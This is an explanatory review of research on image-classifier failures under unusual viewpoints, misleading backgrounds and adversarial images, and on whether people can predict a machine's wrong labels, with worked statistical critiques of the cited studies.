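These correlations measure how closely the formula fits the results it was tuned on, which is easier than predicting new ones. The researchers chose the 12 numbers to maximise the correlation they then reported, and refitted them whenever the number of fully seen objects changed. They don't mention setting aside any orientations, objects or networks for testing. A correlation above 0.8 is still some evidence for the formula, because its terms come from geometry and 12 numbers can't reproduce every detail of a heatmap. A proper test would fit the numbers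 on aeroplanes with one training range, then use them unchanged to predict the accuracy of a new network trained on cars with a different range.

The best fit of the full four-term formula was also bound to be at least as good as the best fit of one or two of its terms, because setting *b* to 0 turns a term into a constant, and adding a constant doesn't affect a correlation.

A cruder use of the formula is a little more convincing. Cooper and colleagues took the fit for 40 fully seen objects and called an orientation "generalizable" if *f* was above 10% of its maximum. Accuracy was well above chance on these orientations and at or below chance on the others, and the same held for networks with fewer fully seen objects. But chance was only 2%, so a network could score well above chance on an orientation and still get most pictures wrong.

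### Neurons that respond alike across views

To explain the pattern, Cooper and colleagues looked at individual neurons in the layer just before the output. For a given neuron and object, let *s* be the average response over the training orientations and *g* the average response over the orientations that the formula marks as generalizable. The invariance score is

1 − |*g* − *s*| / (*g* + *s*)

Responses of 0.8 and 0.6 give a score of 0.86, and responses of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.4. The researchers calculated the same score for the remaining orientations. They excluded every case where either response was below the 95th percentile of all activity, because two near-zero responses can be similar without meaning anything. This rule also removes neurons that respond strongly to the training views and not at all to the others, which are the clearest cases of responses failing to carry over. The reported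 difference between the two sets of orientations may therefore be too small.

Scores were clearly higher for the generalizable orientations, and networks with higher scores were also more accurate on partly seen objects. In most experiments, the scores for partly seen objects were within about 0.1 of those for fully seen ones. Cooper and colleagues conclude that neurons learn from the fully seen objects to detect a feature at many angles. This helps the network recognize a partly seen aeroplane with a similar feature, such as the same kind of tail, without further training.

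This evidence is correlational, because the researchers measured the neurons but didn't change them to see whether accuracy would fall. Recognition also doesn't require neurons that respond alike, since networks recognised the fully seen objects almost perfectly at every orientation, including those where the invariance scores were low. The account also doesn't explain why mainly in-plane turns carry over. The researchers suspect self-occlusion, since an object turned in depth hides some of its own parts.

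### Whether networks learn to handle in-plane turns

The in-plane term works only if the network has seen other objects turned in-plane. In *Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel (2023) trained networks on up to 10,000 wire figures shaped like bent paperclips. The training views showed the figures turned only about the vertical axis, never in-plane. The networks recognised new views about the vertical axis but did badly on in-plane turns, slightly worse than on turns about the remaining axis. Adding random in-plane rotations to the training pictures improved accuracy on in-plane turns but not on turns about the remaining axis.

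This agrees with Cooper and colleagues' finding that the in-plane term matters more when there are more fully seen objects. It may also explain why most of the networks Abbas and Deny tested did only slightly better on in-plane turns than on out-of-plane ones. Those networks were trained mainly on upright photographs, with few objects turned in-plane. The formula has no variable for how much a network was trained on such turns, so this training affects its predictions only when someone refits the 12 numbers.

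Siddiqui and colleagues also found a problem with the small-angle term, which depends only on the nearest training view. They trained a network on views at −15° and 15° and tested it at 0° and 30°. Both test views are 15° from the nearest training view, so *A* is 0.92 for both, but the network was more accurate at 0°, between the two training views. With three or more views spread round the axis, accuracy in the gaps was much higher than it would be if the network only matched each image to the nearest view. Many views packed into a range of 60° didn't help outside that range. Spreading training pictures round the whole axis should therefore help more than adding more from a few similar angles.

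In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) question whether networks learn anything general about rotation. They rotated handwritten digits in-plane in steps of 45°. The training set contained nine of the digits at all eight angles and the tenth at every angle except upright. Three kinds of network, including a convolutional network and a vision transformer, did much worse on the missing upright digit than on new images of the combinations of digit and angle they had seen. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, but using smaller steps between the angles did.

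Perin and Deny derive their own error formula from the theory of infinitely wide networks, which label a new picture according to its similarity to the training pictures. For two digits, each turned to *N* evenly spaced angles, it is

error = (1/*λ*<sub>*N*</sub>) / (average of 1/*λ*)

To get the values of *λ*, they list the pictures so that the two digits alternate, then split the pattern of similarities between the pictures into frequencies. Each *λ* is the strength of one frequency. The fastest frequency, with strength *λ*<sub>*N*</sub>, switches sign from each picture to the next, so it captures the difference between the two digits. The error is small when the digits look very different, which makes *λ*<sub>*N*</sub> large, or when the angles are close together, which makes the average of 1/*λ* large. Unlike Cooper and colleagues' formula, which has 12 numbers fitted to the errors it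 predicts, this formula has none. The formula closely tracked the exact theoretical error for pairs of digits, and an extended version roughly followed the accuracy of an ordinary trained network on all ten digits.

On this account, a network recognises a rotated digit only if it looks enough like the pictures the network was trained on. An upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4, and training on other upside-down digits does little to correct that. But Cooper and colleagues' networks recognised aeroplanes at large in-plane rotations, even though the training pictures had shown only other aeroplanes at those rotations.

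The objects may explain part of the difference, because aeroplanes share wings and tails while digits have less in common. The architecture may matter too. ResNet-18 averages its filters' responses over the whole picture before choosing a label, and Perin and Deny found remarkably low errors for a network of that type. They suggest that it detects local details that all rotations of a picture share. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Cooper and colleagues report the same pattern for a vision transformer. Perin and Deny acknowledge that their theory may not hold for larger networks, richer images or other training methods.

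### New combinations of category and viewpoint

Identifying a particular aeroplane is harder than labelling it "aeroplane", because a network that only has to name the category can use what it learned from every other aeroplane in its training set, including those photographed from the angle missing for this one. The fire engine in the worked example might be easy to label "fire truck" from the front if the training set included front views of other fire engines.

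In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested a case closer to ordinary classification. They arranged pictures in a grid with one row per category and one column per viewpoint. One grid had six kinds of toy vehicle, such as buses and helicopters, photographed on a turntable from six directions. They held back one cell in each row and column for testing, trained networks on some of the remaining cells, and then increased the number of training cells while keeping the number of training pictures the same. The networks had to identify both the category and the viewpoint.

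Networks trained on more combinations did much better on the held-back ones, although they had fewer pictures of each combination. They did slightly worse on new pictures of the combinations they had trained on. The extra combinations could have helped simply because some were close in angle to the held-back ones. To check this, the researchers started with the closest viewpoints and added increasingly distant ones, and accuracy still rose. A developer with a fixed number of training pictures can therefore improve accuracy on unfamiliar combinations by spreading the pictures over more combinations, even if ordinary test scores fall a little.

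These results come from small grids, and every held-back viewpoint had appeared in training with some other category, so they provide little evidence about viewpoints that are rare for every category, such as the view from underneath. In one test, the researchers did use entirely new viewpoints, showing car models only from angles between front and side in training and between side and back in testing. More varied training improved accuracy in that test too.

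Madan and colleagues also found that two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint, did far better on new combinations than one network with shared layers, even when the separate pair had an eighth as many neurons. They explain the result with a score for each neuron that combines selectivity and invariance. Selectivity is (*p* − *q*)/(*p* + *q*), where *p* is the neuron's average response to its preferred category and *q* is its average response to the others. Invariance is 1 minus the range of the neuron's responses to its preferred category across viewpoints. The score is the square root of their product. A neuron with *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.2 and responses between 0.7 and 0.9 has a selectivity of 0.6, an invariance of 0.8 and a score of 0.69.

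A neuron can't both respond strongly to a category and ignore category, so a shared network has to divide its neurons between the two tasks. Scores were higher in the separate networks and rose with the number of combinations, as accuracy did. This supports Cooper and colleagues' account of their own networks, though this evidence is also correlational.

### Models whose training views are unknown

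Using Cooper and colleagues' formula requires knowing which views of an object the network has seen. The researchers knew this because they rendered every picture themselves. Nobody has such a record for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures. The networks in the study were also small and learned from fixed labels, so it is unclear how far the pattern holds for current vision-language models.

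A rough guess about the training views may still be useful. *Every9D-22M* (2026), a paper on a large collection of real objects with labeled orientations, reports that the viewpoints in ImageNet3D, a photo dataset, "concentrate sharply along the equator", meaning that most cameras were about level with the object. If a model had seen a bus only from level cameras, a view from directly above or below would be at least 90° from every training view. *A* could then be no higher than 0.5 and *E* no higher than 0.71, so the formula would probably predict failure. That prediction agrees with common sense, but this reasoning doesn't show how many overhead pictures a large model needs before the prediction stops holding.

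Tests on newer models suggest that even small turns reduce accuracy. Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) tested seven image encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP2 and DINOv3, in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*. They gave each encoder labelled example pictures from one camera angle and used its output to mark which pixels belonged to the object in pictures from other angles, up to 90° away. The score was the area of overlap between the marked and true regions, divided by the total area the two covered. This score fell fastest over the first small changes of angle and then levelled off. The logistic curve for *A* can follow that shape only if its steepest part is near *A* = 1, which would leave almost no range of small turns that are safe.

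The encoders also differed a lot. With examples at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, DINOv3 scored 0.81 on the angles in between and TIPS scored 0.67. With examples at 0° only, DINOv3 fell to 0.77 and TIPS to 0.46. The task was marking pixels rather than naming objects, but the result suggests that a curve fitted to one model may be badly wrong for another.

*Not all Views are Created Equal* gives a stronger reason to doubt that one formula could work for every model. The researchers called a view unstable if a small camera movement greatly changed the numbers a model produced for the picture. They sorted unstable views into those that hide an object's shape, such as a painting seen edge-on, and those that are merely unusual. The average overlap between the nine models' sets was 0.52 for shape-hiding views but only 0.12 for unusual ones, where 1 means identical sets. The automatic sorting was imperfect,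 which may explain some of the disagreement. But if most of it is real, which views are unstable depends heavily on the model and its training data, and can't be predicted from the object's shape alone.

The same researchers could detect unstable views without knowing the training views, by training a simple classifier on each model's output. It separated stable from unstable views with 82% to 97% accuracy on rendered household products and 72% to 77% on real videos. But a model can still recognize an object from an unstable view. On the real videos, CLIP named 68% of objects correctly from unusual views, compared with 79% from stable ones, so flagging every unusual view as an error would mostly produce false alarms. This method also needs the model's output for each view, whereas Cooper and colleagues' formula needs only orientations.

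In-plane rotation can still make large recent models perform worse. Fogarty, Foster and colleagues (2025) found in *Twist and Compute* that Hunyuan3D 2.0, which builds a 3D model from a single picture, did worse when they rotated the picture. They restored its performance by adding a small network that first detects and undoes the rotation. A similar step could help a classifier with in-plane rotation, but not with rotation in depth.

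People don't seem to find turns in depth harder in the same way. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) builds on classic experiments in which people compared pairs of angular figures. People took longer the further apart the two orientations were, but for the same angle, turns in depth took no longer than turns in the picture plane. Comparing unfamiliar figures is a different task from naming familiar objects, but someone who judged a view's difficulty by their own effort might rate two 90° turns as equally hard when the formula predicts that the network will succeed on one and fail on the other.

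## Objects in unexpected surroundings

Cooper and colleagues' formula predicts errors from an object's orientation alone, but unexpected surroundings can also cause a classifier to mislabel an upright, clearly visible object.

### How background becomes evidence

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 photographs of cows and 1,000 of seals, with these invented counts:

| | On grass | On sand |
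|---|---|---|
| Cows | 950 | 50 |
| Seals | 20 | 980 |

A rule that ignores the animal and labels grass photographs "cow" and sand photographs "seal" is right on 1,930 of the 2,000 photographs, or 96.5%. If the animal were too small or blurred to identify in 200 of them, with the same mix of backgrounds, a classifier that used only the animal would have to guess on those 200 and would get about 100 wrong. A classifier that used the background for them would get about 7 wrong. Using the background would therefore reduce the training error from 5% to 0.35%, so training pushes the weights towards using it.

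The background can cause the classifier to mislabel a cow on a beach. Suppose the animal's shape is somewhat unclear and, on its own, gives odds of 10 to 1 for "cow". In the training set, sand was 980/50 = 19.6 times as common behind seals as behind cows. If shape and background count as independent evidence, the odds of "cow" fall to 10/19.6, or about 0.51 to 1. This is a probability of 34%, so the classifier labels the animal "seal". With the same shape on grass, the odds of "cow" would be 10 × 950/20 = 475 to 1.

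Real photo collections contain clues of this kind. According to *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021), networks can predict an object's category in popular datasets even after the object has been removed from the picture. But networks differ in how much they depend on such clues. When Abbas and Deny rotated the background and left the object upright, the weaker networks they tested lost some accuracy, while the strongest ones were unaffected.

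The best-known story about this problem is probably false. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. It seems to work perfectly until someone notices that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the network has learned to recognise the weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern Branwen, traces the story's sources and finds no record of such an event. The versions contradict each other on whether the network was telling American tanks from Russian ones or camouflaged tanks from empty forest, and on whether it relied on the clouds, the angle of the shadows or the way a roll of film was developed. Branwen thinks the story probably grew out of a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about some early research. The researchers had built their training set to avoid the problem.

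People who tell a similar story, about a network that used snow to distinguish wolves from dogs, usually leave out that the researchers trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. Branwen accepts that biased training data are a real problem, but recommends illustrating it with real cases.

### Animals at new camera sites

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with three photographs of cows, labelled by a commercial service, ClarifAI. For cows in an Alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For a third photograph, also by the sea, the most specific animal label was "mammal".

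Three photographs are weak evidence, so the researchers turned to camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take pictures when they detect heat or motion. The background at each site hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the view. The dataset has 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with 15 kinds of animal. Each site has its own mix of species, so a particular bush can be a good predictor of a particular animal.

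The researchers trained Inception-v3 on pictures taken at ten of the sites on even-numbered days. They tested it on pictures from the same sites on odd-numbered days, and on pictures from nine sites it had never seen. The species and the region were the same in both tests. These are the error rates, leaving out empty pictures:

| | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
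| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping the images around the animal cut the gap in error rates between familiar and new sites from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. This suggests that distant scenery was not the only problem. A crop keeps a rim of background around the animal, and lighting and camera type also vary between sites, since some cameras use infrared and others a white flash. The researchers attribute one error, a bobcat labelled "raccoon" with a score of 0.84, to an unfamiliar pose. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of everything that changes with the site, including the background.

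Adding more training pictures from the same sites hardly improved accuracy at new ones. Accuracy on cropped animals at new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the available training pictures from each training site, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training sites from two to ten also made little difference, though the researchers expected that far more than ten would narrow the gap. They estimated that a species needs about 20 times as many training pictures to reach the same error rate at new sites as at familiar ones. This estimate is rough because the lines it comes from fit the data loosely (average *r*² = 0.26).

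Detecting animals generalised to new sites better than identifying their species. The researchers trained detectors to draw a box round any animal, and scored them on a measure that penalises both missed animals and false alarms. The score fell from about 77% at familiar sites to about 71% at new ones. When they used the most confident detection from each burst of pictures, the two scores were almost equal, at around 85%. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) therefore proposed using one general animal detector everywhere and training only the species classifier on a smaller set of labelled pictures from the new region. Researchers are still studying the problem. *WildIng* (2026) pairs the pictures from the Southwest with others from the Serengeti, where the landscape is different too.

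### An elephant in the living room

Changing the site changes many things at once, but Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) changed only one in *The Elephant in the Room*. They cut an elephant out of a photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room and moved it around. They tested object detectors rather than classifiers. At some positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant "chair". The detector's results also changed for other objects, including some that the elephant didn't touch. It relabelled a chair as a couch and no longer found a cup and some books.

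To find out how common this was, the researchers pasted objects into 29 pictures at closely spaced positions. They scored each result by how well the detector's boxes for the original objects matched those from before the pasting. A score of 1 means the detector still found every original object in the same place with the same label. The score fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of positions. This figure was 6.7% when the researchers excluded positions where the pasted object covered more than a fifth of any original object, and 4.5% when they excluded positions where it covered any part of one.

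So most of the large disruptions happened when the pasted object hid something, which would make the scene harder for a person too. The remaining 4.5% is more surprising, because nothing had happened to the original objects. The unusual combination of objects is only one possible cause. Cutting and pasting also leaves abrupt edges that natural photographs don't have, and the detectors made errors even when the researchers copied an object to another place in its own picture, where it still fit the scene.

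A further test, though only a single example, shows more directly that pixels outside an object can change its label. A detector had labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". When the researchers blanked everything outside the detector's box, the label stayed "zebra". When they also blanked the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, it changed to "dog".

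In Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, Tsotsos suggests that the detectors fail because information flows through them in only one direction, while a person who sees something odd takes a second look. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

### Household objects in random rooms

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) uses real photographs of objects in odd places, rather than images with an elephant pasted in. The researchers paid nearly 6,000 people to take the photographs at home. A phone app told each person which object to photograph and randomly chose one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of 50 rotations and one of three viewpoints. The app showed the required position using a box with labelled faces instead of a picture of the object, to avoid suggesting a typical example. After checking the photographs,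 the researchers kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories.

On those 113 categories, six networks published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet's. ResNet-152 was right 29% of the time. Most objects in these photographs were near the centre and few were partly hidden, so the photographs were not especially hard in other ways. In a pilot study, seven people asked which objects were present were right about 95% of the time.

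This drop combines the effects of background, rotation and viewpoint with everything else that separates a phone picture taken at home from a photograph someone chose to put online, though it is often quoted as the effect of unusual backgrounds. Barbu and colleagues tried to separate the first three. For ResNet-152, they report gaps between best and worst of 15 points across rooms, 20 across rotations and 15 across viewpoints.

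The 15-point gap between rooms is weaker evidence than it appears, because chance could produce most of it. The researchers ranked the rooms separately for each category, from highest to lowest accuracy, and then averaged the top-ranked rooms, the second-ranked rooms and so on. Even if rooms made no difference, one of the four would rank highest in each category by luck. Each category has about 164 photographs, or 41 per room. At 29% accuracy, the score for one room has a standard error of √(0.29 × 0.71 / 41), or about 7 points. The best of four such scores beats the worst by about 2.06 standard errors on average, so chance alone would produce a gap of about 14.6 points. Allowing for very easy and very hard categories lowers this to perhaps 12 points.

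The room is also a crude measure of context. Barbu and colleagues didn't tell people where in the room to put the object or how cluttered the spot should be, and a hammer in a kitchen is much less unusual than a cow on a beach. Even if the true effect of the room is small, stranger surroundings could still have a large effect.

To test the effect of the background in another way, Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, drew a box round the named object in each of the 18,574 photographs in the shared categories and gave networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole photographs. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%. Even if Barbu and colleagues' higher scores rose by the same amount, they would still be at least 15 points below scores on ImageNet.

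*The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* cites this result as showing that background bias causes a large part of the drop. However, besides removing misleading background, cropping makes the object larger in the network's input and removes other objects that the network might have named instead. If a photograph labelled "banana" also shows a mug, the answer "mug" counts as an error even though it correctly names an object in the picture. Borji's own explanation is mainly about this kind of clutter.

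ObjectNet is good evidence that networks from 2012 to 2018 did far worse outside the conditions of web photographs, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in performance is due to context.

Newer models have recovered most of that loss. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its largest model scored 88.2% on the 113 categories ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and 79.0% on all 313. This CLIP-style model learned from 5.4 billion captioned pictures and 22 million videos. It scored 85.4% on ImageNet, so the old gap between the two collections has gone. The comparison with 2019 is loose because this kind of model only chooses among the phrases it is given, and a shorter list is easier. Size still matters, as the smallest model in the same family scored 71.9% on the shared categories. Nobody appears to have published ObjectNet scores for models released in 2026.

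### Objects that don't fit, and objects that should be there

A model can have high accuracy on ObjectNet and still use context, since a hair dryer in a kitchen is only slightly out of place. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, looked for stronger conflicts and asked vision-language models whether an object was in a picture. GPT-5 missed a large train in an office and, in another example, reported a ball on a baseball field where there was none. Context can therefore cause a model to miss an object that is out of place or report an expected object that is absent.

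For questions about objects that were present, the researchers gave GPT-5 the names of the larger things in the picture, but not the picture itself, and asked whether a particular smaller object would be there too. If GPT-5 answered "no", the object counted as out of place. For questions about absent objects, they found the most similar other picture in the collection and used CLIP to pick the missing objects that best matched it. The full test has 1,000 questions of each kind, and random guessing would score 50%. The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 79.6%, and GPT-5 scored 78.8%.

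A comparison with randomly chosen objects isolates the effect of context better than these totals do. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| | Present, random | Present, out of place | Absent, random | Absent, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82 | 72 | 96 | 84 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83 | 74 | 97 | 84 |
| InternVL3-9B | 81 | 69 | 98 | 82 |
| Emu3-Chat | 67 | 49 | 97 | 81 |

GPT-5's score dropped by about 10 points on out-of-place objects and about 12 on objects that were expected but absent. Part of each drop may have a cause other than context. The out-of-place objects all came from the smaller half of the objects in their picture, and small objects are harder to see. Size is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because GPT-5 also did worse in *ORIC* than in an older test, POPE, on objects of similar size. It found 84% of large objects in *ORIC* and 94% in POPE. CLIP may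 have picked some of the absent objects because they look like something in the picture. In one example, the model is asked about a sheep in a field that contains only a cow. A model that answers "yes" may have mistaken the cow for a sheep rather than expected a sheep there.

A smaller experiment found a much larger drop that is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues took 50 questions from POPE that four models answered almost perfectly and asked about different objects in the same pictures. For a baseball field, for instance, they replaced "baseball bat" with "vehicle". Accuracy fell to around 60%. A vehicle at the edge of a field may be harder to see than a bat in a player's hands, so visual difficulty could still explain the drop, although Li and colleagues argue that it can't because the pictures were identical.

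Training can reduce one of the two errors, reporting objects that are absent. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B further on 600 questions of this type, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on absent objects rose from 84.7% to 89.8%, but its accuracy on out-of-place objects that were present rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%.

### When relying on context is a mistake

According to Borji, a network that has learned to associate keyboards with monitors may fail on a keyboard by itself, but ignoring context would throw away useful information. People use context too, and Rosenfeld and colleagues note that they can recognise objects out of context but need more time. Neither paper tested people, and *ORIC* gives no human score on its questions, so these experiments don't show whether people and models are misled equally often.

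The invented example of cows and seals helps to distinguish sensible use of context from error. For the unclear animal on sand, "seal" is the best answer as long as the classifier is used on pictures with the same mix of animals and backgrounds as the training set, because about two in three such pictures show seals. On a coastal farm where half the animals on the sand are cows, the same unclear animal would have a 91% probability of being a cow, so "seal" would usually be wrong, even though the picture and the classifier are the same. To anticipate this failure, the farmer would need to know how the training photographs differed from the farm.

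When the view is clear, however, the shape might favour "cow" by 1,000 to 1. Sand then only reduces the odds to about 51 to 1, so a classifier that combined the evidence correctly would still label the image "cow". Missing a clearly visible cow is therefore a mistake even given the statistics of the training set. GPT-5 seems to have made the same kind of mistake when it missed a large train in an office.

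The usefulness of background evidence also depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who asks whether there is a ball in a picture wants to know what that picture shows, and knowing that baseball fields usually have one doesn't help. For a biologist, a picture of an animal far from its usual habitat may be the most valuable of the year, but background evidence is most misleading in such pictures.

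Context is still only a rough guide to individual errors. GPT-5 found 72% of the out-of-place objects in the comparison with random ones, so predicting a miss every time would have been wrong nearly three times out of four.

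## Whether people can guess the wrong label a machine will give

People seem able to tell something about the wrong label a classifier will give an image, but usually not enough to name it. Zhou and Firestone argue that people can often work out the label. They ran eight experiments with adversarial images and wrote in their abstract that human intuition "may be a surprisingly reliable guide to machine (mis)classification". The more limited conclusion comes from later analyses of their data and from new experiments.

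### The "think like a machine" task

Zhou and Firestone told participants that a machine names what pictures show and sometimes gives surprising answers. They said they had collected the pictures that led to those answers, and asked participants to guess the machine's answer for each one. About 200 people took part online in most of the experiments, and 400 in the one with 3D objects.

The pictures came from published sets that other researchers had made to fool neural networks, without considering human vision. Some were *fooling images*, which show no real object but are confidently labeled by a network as something specific, such as a baseball. Others showed a real object or a handwritten digit, changed so that the network labeled it as something else.

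For most experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants who beat chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used Zhou and Firestone's public data to calculate how often people and the machine agreed on average.

Three of the set-ups used the same 48 fooling images, which AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects. When participants chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from another picture, they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. When the other option was AlexNet's second choice, as with "bagel" and "pretzel", they picked its first choice 62% of the time. When all 48 labels were on the screen at once, they matched AlexNet on 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing.

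Zhou and Firestone reversed the task for pictures that look like television static. Participants saw a label such as "robin", five photographs of robins and eight static pictures, and picked the static picture that fitted the label best. They agreed with the machine 29% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and they improved from trial to trial. Zhou and Firestone attributed the improvement to practice. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, an independent analysis of the same data, offers another explanation. The same eight pictures appeared every time, so people could rule out the ones they had already used. This can't explain the whole result, because someone who paired the eight labels with the eight pictures at random would still get one right on average, which is 12.5%. But ruling out pictures would help people with any real knowledge score higher in the later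 trials.

The digit experiment used handwritten digits with up to 14% of the pixels changed. Participants had to pick the machine's wrong answer from the nine other digits and were right 16% of the time, against 11% for guessing. According to the reanalysis, they mostly answered "8", whatever the picture. If the machine's wrong answers are spread evenly over the digits, that habit wouldn't improve on guessing, so something else must have raised their score slightly above chance. The habit suggests that most of the pictures gave them very few clues to the machine's answer.

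In another 22 photographs, the only change was a small patch of coloured noise in the bottom right corner. It made Inception-v3 label a daisy "jaguar" and a subway train "milk can". People picked the machine's label over a random one 73% of the time. However, some of the patches look like tiny pictures of the wrong answer, so people could have recognised it from the patch alone.

The last experiment used 3D models of objects such as a turtle and an orange, with surface textures that made Inception-v3 misclassify them from several angles. When people chose between the machine's label and one random label, they picked the machine's label 60% of the time.

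The chance levels differ too much to compare these percentages directly, so the table includes a correction for guessing, (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance). This is the share of pictures for which someone would need to know the answer to get the same score if they guessed on the rest.

| Pictures | Options | Agreement | Chance | Corrected for guessing | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
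| Fooling images | Machine's label or a random one | 74% | 50% | 48% | 98% |
| Fooling images | Machine's first or second choice | 62% | 50% | 23% | 91% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels | 10% | 2% | 8% | 88% |
| Static | Eight pictures | 29% | 12.5% | 19% | 81% |
| Altered digits | Nine digits | 16% | 11% | 6% | 89% |
| Photographs with a patch | Machine's label or a random one | 73% | 50% | 47% | 87% |
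| 3D objects | Machine's label or a random one | 60% | 50% | 19% | 83% |

The corrected scores range from 6% to 48%, but the share of participants who scored above chance is always between 81% and 98%. That share is 89% for the digits, where people knew the least.

### How 88% and 10% describe the same answers

In the 48-label task, someone guessing at random would match the machine on one picture out of 48 on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of the people with exactly one match. On this measure, 142 of 161 participants, or 88%, were above chance.

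Dujmović and colleagues worked out how a group of blindfolded people would score. The probability that a random guesser gets exactly *k* matches is

*P*(*k*) = C(48, *k*) × (1/48)<sup>*k*</sup> × (47/48)<sup>48 − *k*</sup>

where C(48, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pictures out of 48. This gives 36.4% for no matches and 37.2% for exactly one, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. Adding half of the 37.2% to the 26.4% gives 45%. So a group with no knowledge at all would score 45% on the measure that gave 88%.

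The measure shows whether most people know something, but it is a poor guide to how much they know. If every participant had a 6% chance of matching the machine on each picture, about 87% of them would count as above chance. With a 10% chance, about 98% would. The actual participants matched the machine on an average of 4.86 pictures out of 48, or 10.1%, but only 88% of them were above chance because some did much worse than others. None of the 335 people who did either form of the 48-label task matched the machine on half of the pictures or more.

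Firestone reviewed *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, and the journal published the review with the replies. Firestone defends the first measure by comparing it to a test of a diet. To refute the claim that a diet is totally ineffective, it is enough to show that 95% of dieters lost some weight, even if very little. Firestone also points out that the 88% is more impressive against a baseline of 45% than it would be against the usual 50%.

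Both points are right, and the gap between 88% and 45% is strong evidence that people weren't guessing blindly. But the average matters more for predicting a machine's label, because it is the share of predictions that are correct. In the 48-label task, nine out of ten predictions were wrong.

### When the wrong options look plausible

In the 48-label task, how often people agreed with the machine varied widely between pictures. One fooling image labelled "chainlink fence" by the network does look like a chain-link fence, and people mostly agreed. Another, labelled "computer keyboard", has rows of rectangles. On 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was at or below chance. When Dujmović and colleagues ranked the labels for each picture by how many people had chosen them, the machine's label came ninth on average, while a random label would come about 24th. People could therefore rule out many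 of the labels, but for three-quarters of the pictures their most popular answer was not the machine's.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes, a strategy that works well when the other labels are random. To test this, they took ten of the 48 fooling images and offered four labels for each. One group of 100 people saw the machine's label with three random ones. Another 100 saw the machine's label with three that the researchers had picked for sharing some visible feature with the image. For example, the network had labelled a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the second group's alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

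People agreed with the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% of the time when they were plausible. Guessing at random would give 25% in both cases, so the score corrected for guessing fell from 33% to 5%. The network had all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, including the plausible alternatives, and had given its label a score above 0.99.

In the published review, Firestone objects that this is almost "double-dipping", because the researchers could choose labels that looked right to them and then find that other people agreed. Firestone adds that 28.5% is still above chance, and that Zhou and Firestone had already shown that agreement falls when the alternative is the network's second choice. Dujmović and colleagues accept the danger of double-dipping and don't claim that agreement would be near chance if people could choose from all 1,000 labels. On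 the earlier test, they reply that when a network has over 99% confidence in its first choice, its second choice may not be at all tempting to people.

The exact figure of 28.5% depends on which alternatives the researchers picked, and 49.8% depends just as much on having alternatives that are easy to dismiss. Predicting a network's answer requires ruling out the plausible labels as well as the silly ones, and people mostly failed to do that.

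Agreement also depends on the choice of picture. For each category, Dujmović and colleagues had five fooling images that the network gave the same label with equal confidence. They asked one group of people which image looked most like the category and which looked least like it, then had new groups label the two sets, with random alternatives to the network's label. Agreement was well above chance for the images that looked most like their category and below chance for those that looked least like it. For "tile roof", one image produced 75% agreement and another about 17%. *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), an earlier version of the critique, found a similar spread among ten fooling images with ten labels to choose from. Agreement ranged from 5% to 59%, and people's confidence was far below the network's 99.6%.

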